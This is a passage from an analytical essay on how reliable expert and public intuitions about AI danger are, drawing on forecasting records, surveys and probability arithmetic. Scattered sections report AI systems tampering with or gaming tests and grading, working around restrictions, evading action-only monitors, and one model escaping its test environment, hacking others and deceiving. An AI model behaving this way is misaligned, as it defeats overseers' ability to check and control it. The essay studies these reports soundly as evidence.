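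| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot |
| they often have tools to help them decide | such tools are rare |

People can become skilled at a task that lacks some of the features in the left-hand column. Fire commanders, for example, learn to judge fires even though fires change constantly. But it is hard to see how anyone could acquire such skill without predictable outcomes and feedback, which are also the core of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Larrick and Feiler's later review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

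### Four judgments about AI

Kahneman and Klein did not study AI researchers, but we can compare their conditions for skilled intuition with the work that AI researchers do. Whether that work meets the conditions depends on which judgment we ask about.

Researchers who train a model can see whether its error rate is falling, often within hours. They can also try many small experiments before paying for a large one, and compare each result with what they expected. Their situation is fairly close to a chess player's, so an experienced researcher's hunch that a training run will fail deserves some weight even if the researcher can't explain it. The runs they have practiced on are similar to the ones they are judging, but less so as runs get larger. Few people have overseen many of the largest runs, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one.

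Experts who forecast when an AI capability will arrive have to wait to find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts next year's score on a coding test will know in a year, but someone who forecasts ten years ahead can check only about four forecasts in a forty-year career if they make them one after another. They could make many at once, but a single surprise, such as a new training method, might make all of them wrong together.

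Short forecasts may also be poor practice for long ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress that needs only money and hard work from progress that needs new ideas. People can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. A forecaster can often predict one year ahead by extending a trend, but predicting twenty years ahead also requires guessing which ideas people will need and when someone will have them.

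Researchers have a real opportunity to become good at predicting how a system will behave under a new incentive. Suppose developers start rewarding a coding system for passing tests. It might write better code, or it might tamper with the tests. Researchers can train a system this way and see what it does, perhaps within days, and then repeat the experiment with other incentives.

But this feedback can mislead researchers as the doctor's did. If they penalise the system whenever they catch it tampering, and later stop catching it, it may have stopped tampering or become better at hiding it. Researchers who assume it has stopped will grow more confident either way. They can reduce this problem by keeping some checks out of the training. The gap between the systems they learned from and the one they are judging is wider when the new system is more capable than any they have studied, because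 it may find ways to earn the reward that earlier systems could not.

Nobody has practised judging whether a much smarter system would escape control, because nobody has yet tried to control a system far more capable than any human. Researchers can test whether existing systems break out of closed environments, and they get answers quickly. But they learn only from the escapes they detect, while the worry is about a system that could avoid detection. Kahneman and Klein mention a similar gap in the experience of firefighters who have fought many fires, but none in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the supports has unexpected damage.

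This counts against confident intuitions on both sides. A researcher may have switched off thousands of programs without trouble and feel sure that people always could, but none of those programs could resist. Another may have spent years watching systems find loopholes in their instructions and feel sure that a smarter one would break free, but has never seen a system outwit everyone responsible for it.

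Neither researcher has to stay silent. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, not to arguments that draw on what researchers know about AI.

Organisations can sometimes replace unskilled intuition with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better than human judges in 63 and worse in only eight. Formulas have an advantage when the available signs only weakly predict the outcome, because they use the same information in the same way every time. But to build one, people need a measurable outcome and a collection of similar cases. Banks have records of many loans that customers repaid or failed to repay, but no such records exist for superintelligent systems.

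### An early attempt to assess AI experts

Armstrong and Sotala applied these ideas to forecasts of human-level AI well before the recent surveys. They compared the task with Shanteau's features and found only one that was clearly favourable, namely that people expect such predictions to contain errors. They noted that most AI experts would get no feedback on their forecasts. They therefore expected the forecasts to be poor.

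They then examined 95 predictions from a database that went back to 1950. Experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart, so many must have been badly wrong. They also found weak evidence that people favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead. If people in every decade predict human-level AI in about twenty years, the earlier predictions are wrong. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the rest.

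Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, came from a mistake. Of the predictions they counted as expert, 34% fell in the range of 16 to 25 years, compared with 39% of the others. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explained that they had misread a column in a spreadsheet. The column marked predictions that were reached by relying on expert authority, not predictions made by experts. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

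Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the type of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show which group was most accurate. Selection may also explain the first group's early dates, since people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it.

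Without the mistaken comparison, this precedent supports scepticism about expertise less than it first seemed to, because it is no longer evidence that AI experts forecast no better than anyone else. The lack of feedback and the wide disagreement among the predicted dates are still reasons to distrust a confident date, though neither shows whether human-level AI will come early or late.

Armstrong and Sotala also argue that if many people go through the same training and reach opposite conclusions, their conclusions cannot come from the training. This is slightly too strong, because two doctors can disagree about a difficult case and both still diagnose better than a layperson. But large disagreements limit how accurate a group can be on average. Someone who wants to rely on one side's intuitions needs a reason to think that side is more skilled, beyond a qualification that both sides have.

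### What each group has practised

People who appeal to expert opinion about AI danger may have any of several professions in mind. Experts in each have practised something relevant, but none have practised controlling a system much smarter than they are.

Machine-learning researchers have the most practice at predicting whether a method will work, and their success at this could make them overconfident about other questions. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts, who may be good at judging how well a company will do but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a researcher may be the best judge of whether a new method will make a model more capable, but no better than a layperson at judging what a far more capable model would do to its owners.

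Safety researchers' work is closer to the question of control. They study how AI systems respond to incentives and try to make the systems misbehave. They can also plant a fault in a system and see whether colleagues find it. This is a small version of the calibration Cummins demanded, because the researchers who planted the fault already know the answer. But safety researchers practise on systems that people can still inspect and retrain. They also look for failures all day, which may lead them to expect failure too often, as a doctor who sees only sick people might overestimate how common a disease is.

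Forecasters practise putting probabilities on events and learn exactly how often they were right, which should help them notice overconfidence on any subject. This practice is less useful for very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is about 90% if the forecaster is right, but it is still about 37% if each event really had a 1% chance. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the forecaster can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance. Most forecasting questions are also about familiar kinds of event, such as elections, and forecasters may be worse at judging something unprecedented.

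In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology changes over time, not about the technology itself. If so, a machine-learning researcher who predicts upheaval is relying on a view of history that they may never have studied. Their argument is a reason to listen to historians of technology, who have studied what happened after many earlier inventions.

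But Fisher and Severini describe these disagreements as subjective and philosophical, which suggests that historical knowledge alone won't settle them. Historians usually know how a story ended before they study it, so they get more practice explaining outcomes than predicting them. They could test themselves by reading about unfamiliar inventions up to a certain date and predicting what came next. Even then, they would be learning from technologies that had no goals of their own.

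It makes sense to ask each group about the part of the problem it has practised. Kahneman and Klein note that engineers and weather forecasters often decline to answer questions outside their competence, because they know someone else is better placed to answer. But an AI researcher who declines to answer a question about control has nobody more experienced to recommend.

### Whether expertise protects against framing

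Training does not always remove errors, even in an expert's own subject. In an early study, Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked skilled statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments needed. The statisticians chose badly when they relied on intuition, although they knew the rules that would have given better answers.

Kahneman and Klein think that the processes behind faulty intuitions operate only when people lack a skilled response. If they are right, the wording of a question should have little effect on how AI researchers judge a training run, but it should affect how they judge something on which they have had no feedback. The form of a question changed AI researchers' forecasts in the 2023 survey, but members of the public were not asked the same questions in that survey.

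Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did question both groups in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system. As in the 2023 survey, some participants gave probabilities for set dates (2024, 2034 and 2100), while others gave years for set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%).

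To compare the formats, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. These are the resulting median probabilities:

| Group and year | People who were given dates | People who were given probabilities | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, by 2034 | 30% | 12% | −18 |
| Public, by 2034 | 30% | 15% | −15 |
| AI researchers, by 2050 | 49% | 50% | +1 |
| Public, by 2050 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
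| AI researchers, by 2100 | 71% | 90% | +19 |
| Public, by 2100 | 70% | 97% | +27 |

The format changed both groups' answers in much the same way. People who supplied years seemed more doubtful about the next decade and more confident about the end of the century. Dreksler and colleagues report no significant difference between the formats, but their test compared the years in which people's estimates reached 50%, where the two formats agree. It therefore could not detect the differences in earlier and later years.

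The researchers seemed more easily swayed than the public about 2034 and less so about 2100. The 2100 result is hard to interpret because people who were asked for years could not answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues asked separately for the chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, the median was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers. The missing option therefore probably distorted the public's answers more, which could explain their larger shift about 2100 without appealing to expertise.

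The comparison for 2034 is fairer. Leaving out "never" should have pushed people towards earlier dates and so raised their estimates for 2034, but both groups gave lower estimates. The mean estimate fell by about 10 points among the researchers and 9 among the public. Judging from the number of participants and the spread of their answers, the difference between those two drops has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The change of format clearly affected the researchers, but it may have affected them somewhat less than the public, or somewhat more.

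Other differences between the groups make it harder to isolate the effect of expertise. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, while the public sample came from a website whose members regularly answer surveys for money. The researchers also used AI systems such as ChatGPT much more often. If familiarity with the technology were enough to protect people from framing, we would expect the researchers' answers to have shifted less.

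The researchers surveyed are experts in building AI, not in consciousness. Nobody can tell them whether a guess about a machine's experience was correct, so Kahneman and Klein would not expect them to have a trained intuition about it. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that researchers are equally easy to sway on subjects where they do get feedback. It is more relevant to their judgments about AI escaping human control, where they also get no feedback.

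A better test would ask researchers and the public about two subjects, using both question formats for each. The subjects could be the results of training runs due to finish next month and the chance that people will lose control of AI. If Kahneman and Klein are right, the researchers' answers should change less between formats than the public's on the training runs, but not on losing control.

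## How forecasts about AI have fared

Researchers can check some judgments about AI without running a new experiment, because the dates covered by many earlier forecasts have now passed. Most of these forecasts were about how fast AI would improve. The forecasters mostly underestimated the pace, but that does not establish whether they also misjudged the danger.

### The tournament's first results

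The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 172 questions, and by mid-2025 events had settled 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
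| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster change in climate technology, which hurt their accuracy because progress there was slow. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

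Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. The participants did have forecasting skill, since members of the educated public did far worse, at about the tournament's third percentile, but that skill added little to what extending a trend could provide.

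An earlier contest produced similar results. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The researchers' improvement fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people learn from quick feedback. But the superforecasters could see the same scores, so feedback alone was evidently not enough.

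The superforecasters have since changed their minds. METR, a research organisation, measures the longest software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of human expert work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected models to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026.

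Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already reached three hours that April. Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate, with most forecasters correctly expecting little effect on output or employment by now.

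Some people who fear AI made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed ten months away would take about fifteen. This error is smaller than those of most other forecasters, but it shows that people who expect danger from AI can still misjudge the timing.

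### Solving a famous problem without human help

The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey made an especially large mistake about mathematics. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems that each carried a million-dollar reward, and "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast reached even odds in 2050. This was the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks, ten years after the date for wiring a new house. Todd reports that the median date in the December 2024 round was even later, about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after that round.

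Other forecasters answered easier versions of the question. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows that this panel's question also counted AI that would "substantially assist" in a solution. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

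On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Mathematicians had been unable to solve it for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal AI system and supplies a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

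This comes close to what Grace and colleagues described in their survey. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, almost the same list as the survey's. The agents had a solution about 88 hours later, and another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

The doubt is about what the system may have learned beforehand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but "not without controversy". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI began only after hearing about this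 work, and did not answer when asked whether it had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI denies having seen the work, as Live Science reported that September, and says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

Every model learns from human mathematics, so "without more input" most naturally means without help after someone has set the task. On that reading, OpenAI's run meets the condition whoever is right about Buckmaster's drafts. If the model did learn the method from them, though, few people would call the solution independent.

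The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, fits the wording less well. Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, after working with Anthropic's model Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A computer has verified this proof too. Claude's work clearly counts as substantial assistance, but a mathematician gave it more input than a one-line task.

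Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make an AI do it in less than a year by choosing to, even if none had yet done so. By that definition, the task may have become feasible well before September 2026. The forecast was 27 years and the actual time was less than three, so the forecast was too long by a factor of at least nine.

A forecast of even odds within 27 years leaves some chance for every earlier year, so one early event does not refute it. If the chance had been the same each year, the probability of success within the first three years would have been about 7%, so the researchers should have found the event surprising. It is also the most dramatic example available, and an average over all 39 tasks would be a fairer measure of their judgment.

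The wording of forecasting questions will continue to affect how accurate forecasters appear. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for a solution by an AI "operating independently". The question also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a delay in publication could make a forecaster look more accurate.

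### What the public expected in 2017

People outside the field once expected faster progress than the experts did. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, questioned 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news website The Conversation. Each estimated when a computer would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These are the median dates:

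| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh took the experts' caution as the better guide and suggested that public expectations might need dampening. This was reasonable at the time, because AI had disappointed people before and funding had then dried up.

The dates for even odds are still in the future, so nobody can say yet which group was right. But AI researchers' forecasts have moved closer to the readers'. By 2023, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence, a harder milestone than the one in Walsh's survey, was 2047. That is 14 years earlier than the AI experts' date in that survey and eight years later than the readers'.

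The readers did not necessarily have better intuitions. They came to the questionnaire from an article about an AI program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, and people excited by such news may have been more likely to respond. If the article made human-level AI seem close, an irrelevant factor may have pushed their estimates in what now looks like the right direction. Walsh's comparison is more useful as a warning about experts. They knew the technical obstacles, and may have given too little weight to the possibility that someone would soon overcome several at once.

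### Why this record does not settle the danger question

When the Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The superforecasters had been the most doubtful about Olympiad gold and also gave the lowest estimates of extinction by AI, but the correlations give little reason to infer that people who were wrong about the speed of AI progress are also wrong about its danger.

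That result is weaker than it sounds. The 38 questions ranged from hydrogen to nuclear weapons, so a high score may be poor evidence of how well someone understands AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be more closely related to participants' views of the danger, but four benchmarks that all depend on the general pace of AI progress would be a weak test of this.

There is also a difference between expecting AI to arrive late and expecting it to be harmless. An estimate of extinction within some period combines two judgments:

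> chance of extinction by AI = chance that people build a sufficiently powerful AI × chance of extinction if they do

If a sceptic puts the first at 40% for this century and the second at 1%, the combined estimate is 0.4%. If the proofs of 2026 persuade the sceptic that people are certain to build such an AI, the combined estimate rises only to 1%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would have to change their mind about what the AI would do.

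The same arithmetic applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, which ended with sceptics at 0.12% and concerned experts at 20%. If the two groups had disagreed only about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, the sceptics would have had to give its arrival a chance of 0.6% or less. That is hard to believe, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) by 2030. Most of the sceptics in the debate were superforecasters too, and they were considering the period to 2100, seventy years longer. The two groups probably disagreed much more about the second judgment, which no result in mathematics can settle.

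Judgments about how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it will be are partly linked. If AI improves faster than people expected, they have less time to learn how to control it and to pass laws, so the danger may be greater as well as nearer. This argument needs evidence about how quickly safety research and governments can respond, which the record of forecasts about AI test scores does not provide.

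Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that people with excellent records of forecasting AI capabilities often succeeded by taking a rising graph seriously even when its implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo observes that their forecasts about politics, economics and culture have been much worse, and thinks those areas will increasingly determine what happens. One political question is whether governments would agree to stop building dangerous AI.

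The record weakens one ground for the dismissal intuition. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the recent progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". This is a single example, picked because the critic was wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the fantastic predictions that failed. But whole groups of forecasters also gave Olympiad gold a low probability, which suggests that many careful people had the same reaction as Marcus. Anyone who, like Newport, rejects AI danger on the ground that machines that outthink people belong in a fairy tale should now be less confident. Mitchell instead doubts that such a machine would disregard human values, and faster progress gives her no reason to change her mind.

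### What people can check already

People can already test some parts of the intuition that AI is dangerous, such as whether AI systems pursue goals in ways their developers did not expect, whether they work around restrictions, and whether anyone notices.

In 2026, developers saw all of this happen on a small scale. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Google reported the same month that one of its models had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training, but had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent models, when told to break out of weak simulated environments, evaded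 a monitor more often than earlier models did if the monitor saw only their actions.

People with the danger intuition would expect such findings, but so would many people without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will escape human control. They think there is a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour like this beforehand if AI will escape, and an 80% chance even if it won't, because software often does things its makers did not intend. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise their estimate only to about 5.9%. Evidence on which the two sides' predictions differed would change their estimate much more. For example, if models kept resisting correction after developers had tried hard to train this out of them, that would be difficult to explain as an ordinary fault. If developers could remove the behaviour completely, and it stayed away as models became more capable, the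 danger would look smaller.

### Weinberg's four marks

The danger and dismissal intuitions do badly on most of Weinberg's four marks of a source whose mistakes people can catch.

Intuitions can sometimes be checked against outside evidence. A mathematician who feels sure of a proof can have a computer check it, and someone who feels that AI will misbehave can look at tests of existing models. But no test covers the central claim, which is about a system far more capable than any human. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of such systems at about 50%. He argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the answers will come only when it is too late to use them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock likewise write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good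 proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The dismissal intuition has no better independent support. Humanity's survival so far is hardly evidence about what the kind of system in question would do, because nobody has built one yet. Events could test one part of the intuition, that machines would not match the best human minds at something as hard as research mathematics, and that part has turned out to be wrong.

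Neither intuition has internal coherence, the second mark, when people express it as a number. College graduates gave a 2% chance of extinction in one format and 1 in 30 million in another, so their answers could support either the danger intuition or the dismissal intuition, depending on the format. People within each camp agree far more closely, but that is because the camps are grouped by opinion. The modest judgment that extinction by AI is possible and worth some concern is more stable. AI researchers' median probability of extinction was 5% or 10% on four differently worded questions.

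The forecasting record helps most with detecting margins of error. It shows that forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, and roughly by how much. Todd noticed two habits behind the slow forecasts, including expecting a recent acceleration to fade, and made more accurate forecasts after correcting them. Nobody can measure the error in judgments of danger this way, because AI has caused no past extinctions to check them against. People can still recognise conditions in which intuition tends to fail, such as unfamiliar cases and a lack of feedback. Both apply to questions about superintelligence, which should make people on either side less sure. Strong feelings cannot substitute for a known margin of error, since in 2023 it was just as easy to feel sure that AI would not solve the great problems of mathematics for decades.

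Weinberg's last mark is a theory of how the source works. Psychologists have general findings that might apply, such as the finding that people judge an event more probable when a story makes it easy to imagine. But nobody has shown what produces either of these intuitions. The danger intuition might come from experience of stronger rivals, such as people, armies and companies. It would then be reliable only to the extent that a powerful AI resembles them, and a system that isn't disposed to compete might trigger it mistakenly. The dismissal intuition might come from having heard many predictions of doom that proved false. That experience would help people reject the usual kind of false alarm, but someone who had learned to reject such warnings by their tone would also reject a true one, unless they examined the evidence for it.

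## What the challenge does to a premise treated as beyond doubt

People who treat a premise as beyond doubt can reasonably reject every argument against it only if their confidence is justified. If irrelevant factors often sway an intuition, the intuition alone cannot justify that much confidence, and simple arithmetic shows how far it falls short.

### How unreliability loosens a fixed premise

Suppose someone is 95% confident that agents smarter than humans would be dangerous. They then meet an argument with two premises: any system clever enough to overpower humanity would understand human values, and any system that understood those values would respect them. If both premises are true, such agents are not dangerous. The person gives that only a 5% chance, so they can consistently give the two premises at most a 5% chance of both being true:

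> chance that all the opposing premises are true ≤ 100% − confidence in the claim

Someone who thinks there is about a 5% chance that both premises of an argument are true doesn't have to find either premise absurd. If they treat the premises as independent, they could give each about a 22% chance. With five independent premises, they could give each almost a 55% chance, and so consider every one more likely true than false. A person can therefore find no mistake in a long argument and still reasonably reject its conclusion.

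Confidence in the premises also limits confidence in the danger. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that both premises are true can be at most 70% confident in the danger. If they started at 95%, they have to revise one of the two figures, and which one they should revise depends on what supports the 95%.

Suppose only an intuition supports the premise, and the person would otherwise give it a 50% chance. If they have intuitions like this about 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the intuition is four times as likely if the premise is true, so it should raise their confidence from 50% to 80%. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the intuition is only 1.5 times as likely if the premise is true, and their confidence should rise to 60%.

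| How many times likelier the intuition is if the claim is true | Confidence, starting from 50% | Highest chance for all the opposing premises together | Highest chance for each of five independent, equally likely premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 83% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% | 55% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for the danger intuition or the dismissal intuition, so the figures are only illustrative.

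Irrelevant factors lower the ratio because they produce the same judgment whether or not the claim is true. If the wording of the question starts to decide the reaction of the person whose ratio is four two times in three, pushing them either way equally often, their ratio falls to 1.5. Moving from even odds to 95% confidence takes a ratio of 19. Even someone whose intuitions were otherwise perfect would only just reach that if the wording decided their reaction one time in ten. Anyone who gets from even odds to 95% confidence by intuition alone must therefore assume that irrelevant factors hardly ever affect their intuition.

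Other evidence can supply the support that the intuition lacks. If a person's arguments already make the danger 80% likely, an intuition with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises that to about 86%. But the person must then defend those arguments against objections. They should also check that the intuition is not just a half-remembered version of the same arguments, since that would mean counting the arguments twice.

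The same calculation applies to someone who is 95% confident that AI will not cause human extinction. They can give at most a 5% chance that every step in an argument for the opposite conclusion is true. If they started from even odds and their confidence comes from an intuition with a likelihood ratio of four, they should be only 80% confident, which leaves a 20% chance of extinction. With a ratio of 1.5, the chance is 40%.

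Many people with the dismissal intuition would reasonably refuse to start from even odds, since every past prediction that humanity was about to die out has been wrong. If they start from a 1% chance of extinction, an intuition with a ratio of four lowers it to about 0.25%, and one with a ratio of 1.5 lowers it to about 0.67%. Both results are small mainly because the starting figure was small, and that figure depends on a disputable argument about which past predictions resemble this one. Lowering 1% to 1 in 30 million, the lower of the two figures that college graduates gave, would require a ratio of about 300,000.

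Sceptics can also use this arithmetic to test themselves. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and rejects a five-step argument for it. If they consider the steps equally likely, they can give each one at most about a 25% chance. They can then ask which steps deserve a probability that low. If they would give every step at least 60%, their rejection of the conclusion does not come from their view of the steps.

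### Whether both intuitions lose equally

People can get very different answers by discounting only the intuition they disagree with. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two intuitions are opposite answers to one question and someone starts from even odds. If they give the danger intuition a likelihood ratio of 4 and the dismissal intuition 1.5, they end up 73% confident in the danger. If they swap the ratios, they end up at 27%. Someone who blames the danger intuition on films, or the dismissal intuition on complacency, therefore needs evidence that the influence is real and stronger on that side.

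People often blame films for the intuition that AI is dangerous. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* points out that writers produce such stories mainly to entertain, so a film about murderous machines is no evidence about real ones. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether images from these films affect people's opinions. In March 2020, 1,936 US adults were randomly assigned to read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots, or film villains such as the Terminator.

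On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful sentence with pictures of virtual assistants to 2.22 for the frightening one with pictures of film villains.

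A short exposure might miss the effect of years of watching films. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people twice, six months apart. How often people watched science fiction did not by itself predict a change in their support for AI. Nor did it predict whether they had described AI as a threat when asked what first came to mind. Viewing was related to changes in support only in combination with other habits, such as talking about technology. But both studies measured support for AI, and estimates of the chance of extinction might respond differently.

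Cultural comparisons don't clearly support the film explanation either. *Great Expectations?* reports that evil robots are more popular in Western fiction than in Japanese fiction. If fiction were a major cause of fear, we might expect Western AI researchers to be more worried, but researchers who studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction. This is weak evidence, because Japan is only a small part of Asia and researchers everywhere can watch Hollywood films.

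Fiction may also contribute to the intuition that AI risk can be dismissed. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, almost all the experts said that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. People may stop listening to a warning if it reminds them of a film plot.

There is better evidence that vivid stories increase concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia read about a harm such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some read a story about one victim, while others read statistics about the same problem. Both increased concern, but the stories increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent, was the only one that described an imagined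 future event.

This effect could weaken the danger intuition as well as strengthen it. An author can make extinction vivid by describing one person's death, but extinction would kill billions of people and has not happened yet. If people respond more to one victim than to statistics, they might worry too little about extinction compared with smaller harms. Ward's team did not test stories about extinction.

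Describing AI in human terms had little or no effect on most answers in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. In principle, such descriptions could raise or lower fear, since a reader who imagines a humanlike mind might assume it has ambition or a conscience. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* instead attributes fear of AI partly to a preference for the status quo and a dislike of uncertainty. If novelty were the main cause, familiarity should reduce the fear. But *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. A year may be too short for views to change, and the survey was about the field and its scientists in general.

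People may dismiss a danger because they have never seen anything like it. The consultancy Engagious found some evidence for this when it tested arguments for AI regulation on focus groups of American liberals and conservatives. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants no longer regarded catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering.

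There was no control group, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not have caused the whole difference. Even if it did, the reaction is hard to interpret. A real escape is relevant, but it is only modest evidence if sceptics also expected some escapes. The participants may have overreacted to one striking story, or been wrong to demand a precedent in the first place.

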